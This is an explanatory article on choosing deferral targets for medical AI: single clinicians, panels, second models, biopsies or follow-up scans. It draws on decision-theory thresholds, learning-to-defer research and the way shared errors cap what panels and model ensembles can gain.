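# Where medical AI should send hard cases when single clinicians are less accurate: panels, other models, tests and patient follow-up

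## Why a single clinician may be the wrong place to send a hard case

Medical AI systems read scans, propose diagnoses and recommend tests and treatments. Many also report a confidence score, which a hospital can use to keep a system from deciding its least certain cases. When a system passes a case to another source of judgement or information instead of deciding it, this is called deferral. Deferred cases can make up a substantial part of the workload. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses an AI for virtual urgent care that gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had included only simple complaints and left out incomplete records.

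The deferral target is the person or system that receives the case, usually a single clinician. Suppose a 62-year-old woman has a chest CT scan after a fall, and it shows a nine-millimetre nodule in her lung. The model estimates a 45% chance of cancer, which is in the range where the hospital wants someone else to decide. The radiologist on duty looks at the same images and decides. If the radiologist is less accurate than the model on such nodules, the handover may add errors instead of removing them.

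The hospital has other options. Several radiologists could read the scan as a panel and combine their judgements by vote or discussion. An independent second model, or a group of models, could assess it. The woman could have a further diagnostic test, such as a biopsy. Or her doctors could follow up with another scan in three months to see whether the nodule has grown.

The panel and the second model are opinion-anchored checks, because they compare the first model's answer with what experts or other models judge to be true. The biopsy and the later scan are reality-anchored checks, because they compare it with a measurement or event that does not depend on anyone's prior judgement of the case. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a pathologist still has to interpret the biopsy, but the cells in the tissue are the same however the scan was read. The distinction matters most where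 experts make the same mistake. Five radiologists who all take a certain kind of scar for a tumour will agree with one another, and probably also with a model trained on radiologists' labels.

Where a case is sent also affects who can catch the model's errors. Meaningful oversight requires people who have independent evidence, can recognise an error, can act before it does harm, and answer for the decision. The radiologist on duty answers for the decision and can act in time, but it is less certain that she can recognise an error if the model is better at the task than she is. Her evidence is hardly independent if she has only the same images and the model's score. A biopsy would give her independent evidence. So would the repeat scan, but waiting three months for it may be too long if the nodule is a fast-growing cancer.

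### A model ahead of two physicians in the emergency room

A few years ago, few people would have worried about sending a hard case to a single clinician, because clinicians were usually more accurate than AI. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative models had a pooled accuracy of 52.1%. Expert physicians did 15.8% better, and non-experts did about as well as the models. By the autumn of 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was telling the public that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", a claim that drew a backlash from physicians (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*).

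The best-known evidence for the change is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard Medical School, a Boston teaching hospital and Stanford. It compared physicians with OpenAI's o1 series of large language models, first released in late 2024. Most of the experiments used written teaching cases. One used real emergency patients, and it is the most relevant to deferral because the task was to give a second opinion.

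The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compares the o1 model, an older model called GPT-4o and two specialists in internal medicine on the records of 80 patients. The researchers drew these patients at random from two weeks of emergency arrivals who were later admitted to the hospital. They cut each record off at three points: triage by a nurse, evaluation by the emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, the models and specialists received the same text and listed possible diagnoses. Software then reduced every answer to a plain ranked list of no more than five diagnoses, so that its style would not reveal its source.

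Two other physicians judged the lists. They had already read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They scored each list from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. A 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. The blinding worked, since one judge answered "can't tell" about the source of 84% of the lists and the other about 94%. The published analysis covers 76 patients. The table shows the percentage of lists that scored 4 or 5, with the number of patients, calculated from that percentage, in brackets.

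| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the record contained the least information, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. At admission, the better physician trailed the model by two patients. Two internists at one hospital are also a small sample of the profession. The reference standard, the answer the study treats as correct, depends partly on opinion. Later events informed it, but two physicians decided what condition each patient had, and the same two graded the lists. They gave matching scores on 54% of the lists they compared, which is moderate agreement.

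o1 also relied on information that clinicians had collected and selected. They had asked the questions, felt the abdomen and written down what seemed relevant before the model received anything. From the second stage on, the text included the treating doctors' examination findings and their reasoning about the case. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, told Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the models are very good at integrating information a physician has curated, but poor at other parts of the diagnostic process, such as examining the patient or calling around for missing facts. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write second-opinion lists, which is quite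 different from managing a patient in real time.

Models don't outperform clinicians on every task either. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 29 standard cases to 21 models and found them weakest at differential diagnosis, or listing possible causes, which o1 did so well in Boston. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026), a test on prenatal diagnosis, an attending physician scored 80%, below all three models, while a more senior chief physician beat the models on the reasoning tasks. A hospital that defers to whichever clinician is on duty may therefore get a better or a worse judge than its model.

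### The case against human correction

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion piece titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler and with Neal and Vinod Khosla. They argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because models are improving and physicians who rely on them may lose skill. They conclude that once a model is consistently better than people, a human who corrects it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

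The main evidence that a single clinician may be the wrong place to send a hard case is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that pairing people with AI improved results where the people were better at the task, but worsened them, compared with the AI alone, where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found no advantage for the pairs over the AI alone. One proposed cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after being told that it is more accurate. Highly trained experts do this most.

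Two randomised trials of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, indicate the size of the effect. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), tested diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone had a median score in that trial of 92%, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, so the physicians gained very little from a model that scored much higher than they did. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested decisions about treatment and further steps. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, physicians with it 41% and physicians without it 34%. Physicians with GPT-4 roughly matched the model this time, but Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also writing for the Science Media Centre, suspects that they may have deferred to its answers without thinking independently. Clinicians who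 copy the model's answers preserve its accuracy without checking for mistakes.

Some of the column's authors stand to gain if their view prevails. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has put money into Curai Health, an online primary-care company whose chief executive is his son Neal. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* pointed out that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and that a press release had called the opinion column a "peer-reviewed study". None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at the underlying experiments before relying on the column's summary of them. The authors themselves concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated patients, and that physicians still matched or beat the AI in a few recent studies, for instance on cases with atypical features.

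Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, criticised that weakness in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He draws on decades of hospital quality improvement, in which improving a measurable process often failed to benefit patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care where an AI aid improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the rate of treatment failure. That trial tested clinicians with an aid, so it is only indirect evidence about a model working alone. His general objection still holds, and it also applies to human correction. A panel's approval of a radiologist's reading would not show that the patient did better as a result.

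The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, gave a broader answer in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, saying that "physicians have to be in the loop" and questioning whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he also objected that many of the studies are simulations rather than blinded experiments and that not all of them support the thesis. A framework that the association released the same week with the Digital Medicine Society keeps physicians responsible for weighing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's goals. Much of this concerns who should be responsible for care. Meaningful oversight depends partly on that responsibility, but a person who is fully responsible for a decision can still make it less accurate.

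### What a weaker clinician can still add

A clinician who is less accurate than the model on average can still catch some of its mistakes. In the Boston study, o1 missed the diagnosis at triage in 25 of the 76 patients, and Physician 1 missed it in 34. Given those totals, Physician 1 could have caught anywhere from none to all of o1's 25 misses. If Physician 1 caught all of them, at least one of the two had the right diagnosis for every patient. Xing complained that the paper does not analyze where or for whom the model fails, and without that analysis we can't tell which extreme is closer to the truth.

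A less accurate judge is often right where a more accurate one is wrong. On 70 published cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that GPT-4 named the diagnosis or something very close in 72.9%, compared with 88.6% for o1-preview, an early version of o1. Yet GPT-4 did better on five of the cases. Two models from the same company presumably share more mistakes than a model and a physician do, though this needs to be measured.

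Whether correction helps overall depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of cases on which the model is wrong, *f* the share of those errors that the clinician puts right, and *g* the share of the model's correct answers that the clinician spoils. The change in accuracy is then

*e* × *f* − (1 − *e*) × *g*

and the clinician helps only when *g*/*f* is smaller than *e*/(1 − *e*). In an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel imagined an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Against such a model even a clinician who caught every error would have to spoil fewer than about one correct answer in a thousand, and few people are that restrained. With o1's error rate at triage, 25 in 76, a clinician who caught half the errors would still help as long as she spoiled fewer than about a quarter of the correct answers.

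Deferral changes the calculation because the system hands over the cases where its estimated chance of error is high. The model that assessed the lung nodule might be right on 97% of all scans but only 60% of the ones it defers. Its accuracy across all scans, or a meta-analysis of people checking AI answers in general, is therefore a poor guide to how well the radiologist will do on the deferred scans. She will find those scans harder too, so the hospital has to measure both the model's accuracy and hers on the deferred cases.

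Even a clinician who is right about many of the cases the model gets wrong can do harm if her answer always replaces the model's. If Physician 1's list had replaced o1's for every patient at triage, nine fewer patients would have had the right diagnosis on their list, even after counting any of the model's misses that Physician 1 caught. To benefit from a second opinion, someone has to know which of the two to believe. For the woman with the nodule, it might be better to treat a disagreement between the model and the radiologist as a reason to order the biopsy than to choose which of them to believe.

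A weaker clinician may also bring extra information. KQED's *Will computers ever be able to make diagnoses as well as physicians* reports that Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, once described to Vinod Khosla an "eyeball test", in which a doctor sees two patients with the same temperature, heart rate and blood counts and can tell that one of them is seriously ill. The article also gives engineers' standard response to such stories, which is to ask how to model what the doctor noticed. They may well succeed, but until they do, the doctor at the bedside has evidence that the model lacks. A radiologist who reads only the images has no such advantage. But if she rings another hospital and obtains a scan from five years ago that shows the same nodule at the same size, she has probably settled the case, even if she is no better than the model at reading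 scans.

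## Decision theory for choosing between an opinion, a test and waiting

In decision theory, the best deferral target for a case is the one with the lowest expected loss. A target's expected loss is the average harm from the mistakes that remain after consulting it, plus any harm from delay, plus its price. A hospital should defer only when a target has a lower expected loss than deciding at once. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, prove that this rule is optimal even when a system must choose both an expert and a source of information for that expert. The system finds the best source for each expert, which may be none, and then compares the experts. A doctor who is less accurate than her colleagues can therefore be the right choice if a cheap test improves her answers enough.

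### A worked comparison of five targets

Suppose a model estimates a 15% chance that a man's small lung nodule is cancer. On an illustrative scale, a missed cancer is a loss of 100 and needless surgery is a loss of 20. If his doctors decide now, leaving the nodule alone has an expected loss of 0.15 × 100 = 15. Operating has an expected loss of 0.85 × 20 = 17, so they should leave it alone.

They could ask one radiologist instead. On nodules like this one, her sensitivity (the share of cancers she recognises) and her specificity (the share of harmless nodules she recognises as harmless) are both 0.55. A panel reaches 0.8 on both measures, and a biopsy reaches 0.9. Waiting for a later scan shows whether the nodule is cancer, but if it is, the delay does the patient 40 units of harm. There is also a second model, but it always gives the same answer as the first.

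| Option | Missed cancer | Needless surgery | Delay | Price | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone now | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| One radiologist | 0.15 × 0.45 × 100 = 6.75 | 0.85 × 0.45 × 20 = 7.65 | 0 | 0.5 | 14.9 |
| Panel | 0.15 × 0.2 × 100 = 3 | 0.85 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.4 | 0 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Biopsy | 0.15 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.5 | 0.85 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.7 | 0 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0.15 × 40 = 6 | 1 | 7 |
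| Second model | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 15.1 |

The biopsy is the best choice, although it costs the most. Asking the radiologist is barely better than asking nobody, because she would catch 55% of the cancers but also send 45% of the healthy patients to surgery. The second model costs the least but is the worst choice, because its answer always matches the first model's and so can't change the decision. This would hold even if both models were right on 97% of all scans. A panel is also less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model, a problem known as error correlation.

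The ranking depends on how much harm the delay does. Waiting has an expected loss of 1 plus 0.15 times the harm that delay does to a patient with cancer. If that harm falls from 40 to below 28, waiting becomes better than the biopsy, and at 10 the expected loss from waiting is only 2.5. If the harm rises above about 43, waiting becomes worse than the panel. Two patients with the same 15% chance of cancer may therefore need different targets, because some tumours grow slowly and others spread within months.

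### When information is worth its price

The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from learning a result before deciding, less the cost of obtaining it. The biopsy reduces the man's loss from wrong decisions from 15 to 3.2 and costs 2, so its value is 9.8. The value of the radiologist's opinion is only 0.1.

Her answer is worth so little because it hardly affects whether he should have surgery. Without further information, operating is better than leaving the nodule alone once the chance of cancer exceeds a threshold of 20/(20 + 100), or 16.7%. If she calls the nodule cancer, his chance rises from 15% to 17.7%, just above the threshold, and if she calls it harmless, it falls to 12.6%. A positive biopsy would raise it to 61%, and a negative one would lower it to 1.9%. A result that can't move the chance of cancer across the threshold has no value for this decision, however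 accurate it is.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) used this reasoning to derive two thresholds. Doctors should withhold both the test and treatment below the testing threshold, test only between the two thresholds, and treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the formulas in a form that fits the example. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *B* the benefit of treating a sick patient (here 100) and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one (20). *Se* and *Sp* are the test's sensitivity and specificity, and *c* is its price plus any harm it does. If doctors would otherwise leave the patient alone, testing gains *p* × *Se* × *B* from the disease it finds and loses (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) × *H* from false alarms. Setting the difference equal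 to *c* and solving for *p* gives the testing threshold:

[(1 − *Sp*) × *H* + *c*] / [(1 − *Sp*) × *H* + *Se* × *B*]

If they would otherwise treat, testing gains (1 − *p*) × *Sp* × *H* by sparing healthy patients and loses *p* × (1 − *Se*) × *B* by missing sick ones. The same step gives the test-treatment threshold:

[*Sp* × *H* − *c*] / [*Sp* × *H* + (1 − *Se*) × *B*]

For the biopsy, the thresholds are 4/92 and 16/28, so it is worth doing when the chance of cancer is between 4.3% and 57%. The panel is worth consulting between 6.0% and 42%, and the single radiologist only between 14.8% and 18.8%. The 62-year-old woman whose nodule has a 45% chance of being cancer is inside the biopsy's range but outside the panel's. With the same loss values, her expected loss would be 7.6 with a biopsy, 11 with immediate surgery and 12.2 with the panel.

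These ranges compare each target with deciding immediately. When the hospital can choose among all five, waiting is best for chances between 1.7% and 9.4%, and the biopsy is best between 9.4% and 57%. With these numbers, neither the panel nor the radiologist is ever the best choice.

Doctors can also use the thresholds to decide when to stop. After a positive biopsy, the man's 61% chance is too high for the panel to be worthwhile, and after a negative one, his 1.9% chance is too low. A later scan after the negative biopsy is barely worthwhile, with an expected loss of 1.8 compared with 1.9 for doing nothing more. If the hospital operated only when both the panel and the biopsy indicated cancer, their order would affect the cost of testing but not the accuracy. By Böttcher and Felder's formula, the total loss would be 6.1 with the panel first and 6.8 with the biopsy first, both worse than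 the biopsy alone. The formula treats the errors of the two checks as unrelated once we know whether the patient is sick, though Böttcher and Felder acknowledge that real test results may be correlated.

### Where the simple thresholds go wrong

The formulas treat every test result as positive or negative, with a fixed sensitivity and specificity. But many tests give a number, such as how many millimetres a nodule has grown, and doctors can choose a cut-off that suits the patient's risk. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this choice makes the range of disease probabilities in which testing is recommended too narrow, so doctors who follow the standard thresholds will test too little.

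The thresholds also depend on the patient's values. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If the man with the nodule dreaded surgery enough to double the loss from a needless operation, the biopsy's expected loss would rise from 5.2 to 6.9, almost equal to the loss from waiting, which would stay at 7.

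Djulbegovic and colleagues also describe cases where the classic threshold doesn't apply. A patient who has had a blood clot may have another, and doctors diagnose the second clot only when it occurs. The classic threshold would count that clot twice, as the disease and as the harm the disease causes. To avoid this, Djulbegovic and colleagues assume the patient has the underlying condition and set the threshold at the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If a blood thinner caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of new clots, and the patient considered a serious bleed as bad as a clot, treatment would be worthwhile once the risk of a new clot exceeded 2.5%. Doctors need this kind of threshold when they use a model that predicts future events.

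Doctors' testing can differ greatly from either rule. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) compared doctors' decisions to test for a heart attack with a model's risk estimates and with what later happened to the patients. Doctors tested predictably low-risk patients, who did not benefit, and failed to test predictably high-risk ones.

### How a system learns where to send each case

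A hospital could calculate thresholds by hand for a few conditions, but a system that handles thousands of different cases has to learn the rule from past ones. The usual method is learning to defer, which trains a classifier *h* to make the diagnosis and a rejector *r* to decide whether to hand the case over. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag put both into a single loss in 2020. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write it as the average over all cases of

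(1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × 1[*m* ≠ *y*]

Here *x* is the case, *y* the correct answer and *m* the expert's answer. The rejector *r*(*x*) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each square bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The loss counts the classifier's errors on the cases the system keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it defers. It is lowest when the system defers every case on which the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

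Training can't minimise this loss directly, because small changes to the system usually leave the number of errors unchanged and so don't show how to improve it. Mozannar and Sontag replaced this loss with a smooth one that treats "defer" as one more possible diagnosis, so the options for a lung nodule would be "cancer", "harmless" and "defer". Each training case raises the score of the correct diagnosis, and also the score of "defer" if the expert got that case right. After training, the system picks the option with the highest score. The smooth loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it with enough data and a flexible enough model leads to the best deferral rule.

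With several experts, the system has one "defer" option for each. Rajeev Verma and colleagues extended the loss to this case in 2023. Anqi Mao and colleagues developed a two-stage version that leaves the diagnostic model fixed and trains only the router, which suits a hospital that can't retrain the model it bought. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) reports that Mozannar and colleagues later found that even consistent losses could miss a perfect pairing of a simple classifier and a simple deferral rule. Mao and colleagues' newer losses address this problem for both single and multiple experts.

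The basic loss counts every mistake as 1, but in the example a missed cancer is five times as bad as needless surgery. A medical system therefore needs a version that accounts for unequal harms and prices. Montreuil and colleagues provide one in their work on expert-conditional advice. As in the worked example, their version buys information only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

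They also show how a plausible training method can go wrong. Suppose one expert has a cost of 0.10 without a test and 0.90 with it, while another has a cost of 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert without the test. But if it is trained on the product of a loss for choosing the expert and a loss for choosing the test, it can prefer the second expert, because the first expert's 0.90 counts against her even though the test would not be ordered.

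Learning to defer also uses either the model's answer or the expert's and discards the other. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) points out that this can waste information. If the model has the patient's vital signs and the doctor has heard the patient's history, a diagnosis based on both may be better than one based on either alone.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, instead correct the expert's answer before using it. A radiologist who always measures nodules two millimetres too large would still be useful, because the system could subtract the two millimetres. But the system must decide whether her answers are worth requesting while it is still learning to correct them, and poor early corrections may lead it to stop asking too soon. Their method allows for this, and on four non-medical data streams it had lower losses than seven methods that used experts'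 answers unchanged. However, it needs the true outcome after every case, which a hospital often won't have.

### Why more experts can make the system worse

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that adding an expert can hurt performance in practice, although in theory it can't, because the system can ignore the new expert. They found that this happens because the classifier starts to underfit, meaning that it fails to learn patterns in the data.

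This happens because the diagnoses and the "defer" options must add up to 100%. For a nodule with a 90% chance of being cancer and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the training targets are 50% for "cancer", 6% for "harmless" and 44% for "defer". With ten such experts, the targets for the two diagnoses fall to 10% and 1.1%. The gap between them shrinks from 44 percentage points to 9, which makes the correct diagnosis harder to learn.

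Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds and 75% of the time on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Every new expert covered new breeds, so the group became more capable. Yet when the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with one standard training loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with another.

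For each training case, their remedy gives credit only to the expert the system rates highest among those who got the case right. On the dog images, this kept the error between about 41% and 42% for both losses, however many experts there were. The results were less consistent on Chaoyang, a dataset with answers from real people. With the first standard loss, going from two experts to eight raised the error from 1.3% to 3.4% without the remedy and from 1.2% to 2.0% with it. With the other loss, the remedy reduced the error from 1.5% to 1.0%. A hospital that makes each of its radiologists a separate target could soon have eight or more.

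Most research on learning to defer uses simulated doctors. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's suggestions 92.3%. Standard learning to defer, which chose between the AI and the unaided radiologists, scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

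When Sun and colleagues let the system also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's suggestion, accuracy reached 97.5%, and the system deferred 38% of cases. A simple training loss did better than the formal one, and the router could achieve this result using only the name of the condition, without the X-ray. The gain is large for such a small dataset and needs to be replicated. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues had to pool up to ten of them into one, and the study can't show whether a system could learn which radiologist to ask.

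### The accuracy that matters is on the deferred cases

The expected-loss rule assumes that the hospital knows every target's accuracy on the deferred cases. If the hospital uses accuracy averaged over all cases instead, it can choose the wrong target. Suppose the panel in the worked example has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 across all nodules but only 0.7 on the ones the model defers. Using the average, the hospital would calculate an expected loss of 4.2 and choose the panel over the biopsy. The panel's expected loss on the deferred nodules would actually be 10.6, about twice the biopsy's 5.2.

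Deferral can change how accurate people are by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) set three deferral methods to hand over 10% of a collection of chest X-rays. The methods handed over between 38% and 48% of the images showing a collapsed lung, a condition present in about 3% of the training images. The person receiving these cases would see a very different mix from ordinary practice.

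Pesenti and colleagues tested whether such a mix affects accuracy by asking 226 members of the public to sort images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% of the images were smooth, possibly because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. Radiologists may be less affected, but a hospital can't assume they will be as accurate on a batch of deferred cases as they usually are.

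Accuracy also changes over a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the worked example, if the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity both fell from 0.55 to 0.54, the expected loss from asking her would rise to 15.2, making it worse than deciding immediately to leave the nodule alone.

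Mou and colleagues built two systems that allow for this drift. One learns a separate deferral rule for each point in the day, and the other also uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested both on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, and no real clinician has yet used either. The simulated radiologist's changes in accuracy followed a study of tired trainees, but were exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart. They measured performance by the chance that a system ranks a random patient with a condition above one without it. Averaged over 14 findings, this chance was 0.84 for both new systems and 0.79 for ordinary learning to defer.

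The expert's recent record is also incomplete because it covers only the cases the system sent her. If the system stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect when she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still sending her an occasional case. Someone must then establish the correct answer, which for a lung nodule would usually require a biopsy or a later scan.

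## Why shared errors limit what panels and ensembles can add

A panel can be much more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed this in 1785 in what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose each radiologist on a panel classifies 70% of lung nodules correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right for 78.4% of nodules, because all three are right for 34.3% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right for another 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). A majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of seven 87.4%. If the model is right 85% of the time, the hospital needs seven of these radiologists to beat it.

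The theorem assumes two possible answers and judges who all have the same chance of being right, which is above one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

If each judge is right less than half the time, a larger panel is less accurate, and a model may well defer nodules that most radiologists get wrong. If five independent radiologists each have a 40% chance of being right about a nodule, their majority vote is right only 31.7% of the time. When each judge is right slightly more than half the time, extra members improve accuracy very slowly. The single radiologist in the worked example had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55, and it would take about 70 independent radiologists like her to reach the 0.8 assumed for the panel.

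### When one scan misleads everyone

Independent votes are hard to get. Radiologists who vote in secret can't influence one another, but their votes will still be correlated if they rely on the same evidence, methods or assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Doctors often have similar training, follow the same guidelines and read the same patient record.

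Suppose four in five scans are clear, and each radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. The rest are misleading, perhaps because a scar looks like a tumour, and each radiologist reads only 30% of those correctly. Each radiologist is right 70% of the time overall, but the panel does worse than Condorcet's theorem predicts.

| Radiologists on the panel | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one scan in five misleading |
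|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.9% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

As the panel grows, it becomes more accurate on the clear scans and less accurate on the misleading ones. Its accuracy therefore approaches 80%, the share of scans that are clear, and no panel of these radiologists, however large, would beat the model's 85% accuracy.

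### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would be as precise as the panel. Suppose *n* radiologists each estimate a nodule's diameter, their errors all have variance *s*², and the average correlation between two radiologists' errors is *r*. The variance of their average estimate is the sum of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r* × *s*², divided by *n*²:

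*s*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five judges whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent judges, and at *r* = 0.6 they are equivalent to 1.5. Adding judges can't raise the effective number above 1/*r*, which is 5 at *r* = 0.2 and 1.7 at *r* = 0.6.

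The formula is exact for averaged numerical estimates when the judges' errors have equal variances, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. For votes it is only approximate. In the example with misleading scans, two radiologists are both wrong on 13% of scans, compared with 9% if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.19. The formula counts five such radiologists as 2.8 independent ones, and their majority is about as accurate as that of three independent radiologists. But the formula counts an unlimited panel as about five independent radiologists, whose majority would be right 84% of the time, while the panel's true limit is 80%.

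The formula can go wrong because it uses only the correlations between pairs of judges, while a majority depends on how all of them vote together. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an extreme case with three judges who are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. The formula counts them as three judges whether the majority is right 25% or 75% of the time. The majority is right 25% of the time if all three are right on a quarter of cases and exactly two are wrong on the rest. It is right 75% of the time if all three are wrong on a quarter of cases and exactly one is wrong on the rest.

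*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

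A hospital that measures *r* from raw answers has to measure it separately for cancers and harmless nodules. Otherwise, two accurate readers will appear highly correlated simply because both usually give the right answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the same separation for repeated answers from a single model.

### The questions that every member gets wrong

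A majority vote among models always outputs an answer that at least one of them gave. So does a router, which picks one model for each question, and a cascade, which passes a question to a stronger model when the first is unsure. If every model is wrong, the output is wrong too. Chen's June 2026 preprint therefore puts the upper limit on accuracy for these combinations at 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Such a combination can beat its best model by at most that model's error rate minus β.

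Chen measured β on 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. The main test used competition mathematics problems, which a program could mark. He also ran tests with fewer models on programming and graduate-level science.

| Task | Models | Questions | Every model wrong (β) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 94.8% |
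| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 100% |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 87.3% |

In mathematics, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time, so a perfect router could have gained 11.2 percentage points. The estimate of β, the share of problems that every model got wrong, is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, less than half the share that Chen observed. He attributes the gap to problems that all the models get wrong together, which pairwise correlations don't capture.

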